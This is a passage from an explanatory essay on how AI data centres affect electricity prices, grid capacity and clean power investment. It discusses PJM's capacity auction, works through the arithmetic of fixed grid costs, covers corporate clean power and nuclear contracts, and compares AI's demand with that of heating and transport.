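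In its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM blamed an earlier shortfall on both the surge in data centres and shortages in global supply chains. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, put more of the blame on PJM itself. In *Full of Cold Air*, they rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimated that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

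Both explanations can be right. If a badly designed auction turns a small shortage into a very high price, either fixing the auction or cutting data centre demand would lower bills. The market monitor's figures show the effect of removing data centres while keeping the auction rules the same, so they don't measure how much the same data centres would add to bills under better rules.

Forecasts can raise prices before anyone builds a data centre, so, as in Britain, a project that never opens can still cost other people money. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reported that in November 2026 state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

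### When a data centre lowers prices

More demand can also make electricity cheaper. Power lines and power stations cost about the same whether people use them heavily or lightly, so a new customer who needs no new equipment spreads that cost over more kWh. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 TWh, which works out at 5 cents per kWh. A group of data centres then buys another 5 TWh:

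| New equipment needed | Fixed costs | Fixed cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 billion | 4.0 cents |
| $250 million a year | $1.25 billion | 5.0 cents |
| $400 million a year | $1.4 billion | 5.6 cents |

In general, the fixed cost per kWh falls if

new fixed costs ÷ extra electricity sold < old fixed costs ÷ electricity already sold

The IEA likewise says that new demand can lower prices where a grid has spare supply, especially if the demand is steady, and raise them where supply is already tight. Supply in PJM is clearly tight. Heat pumps and electric cars affect prices in the same way, and cars that charge at night are among the best kinds of demand for a grid. Where data centres make new equipment necessary, regulators can also protect households by charging the data centres for it.

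A data centre that can cut its demand for a few hours needs less new equipment. The agency suggests faster connections for companies that agree to do this. The gas plants and batteries at data centres could also supply the grid on a winter evening, though running the gas plants would add emissions.

### Clean power that AI companies pay for

Technology companies are among the largest buyers of clean power. According to BloombergNEF, companies worldwide announced contracts for a record 46 GW of wind and solar in 2023, and Amazon signed 8.8 GW of that, or 19%. These contracts promise developers a fixed price for many years, which makes it easier to borrow money to build wind and solar farms. A farm that is built only because of such a contract does not reduce the clean power available for heat pumps or electric cars.

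Some companies have also paid for technologies that can supply power on calm, dark evenings. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so that its owner could afford to restart it. The IEA reports that a data centre operator recently signed up for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the previous record. The agency thinks the deal will help make long-duration storage a commercial product. If it does, electric heating could gain more than AI, because demand for heating varies much more with the weather.

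These benefits are real but uncertain. AI's effect on investment also seems narrow. The agency's study of share prices found that investors expect AI to help makers of turbines and electrical equipment, some nuclear companies and a few start-ups, but not energy companies in general. New reactors take many years to build, and the data centres need power now.

### What AI shares with heating and transport

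Grid capacity and electricity at peak hours are the resources that AI most clearly shares with heating and transport, and both are local. Cancelling a data centre in Virginia would not help a Dutch driver waiting for a charger, and it would help a family in Virginia only if their part of the grid was short of capacity or their bills fell. The competition will grow as more people give up gas and petrol, because the main way to cut emissions from heating and transport is to run them on electricity from the same grids.

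Almost none of the money technology companies invest in AI would otherwise have gone into heat pumps. AI and heating compete for money mainly through electricity bills and public budgets, for instance when a state gives data centres a tax break and forgoes revenue it could have spent on home heating.

People's concern for the climate seems to be the least limited resource, while their attention is somewhat limited. The staff of a grid operator or a small campaign group have limited hours, so they do have to choose between working on AI and working on heating. Some work on data centres also helps heating and transport. A planner who removes a speculative data centre from the grid connection queue can free capacity for a charging hub, and a campaigner who gets a data centre's owner to pay for its grid upgrade makes it cheaper for the neighbours to run heat pumps.
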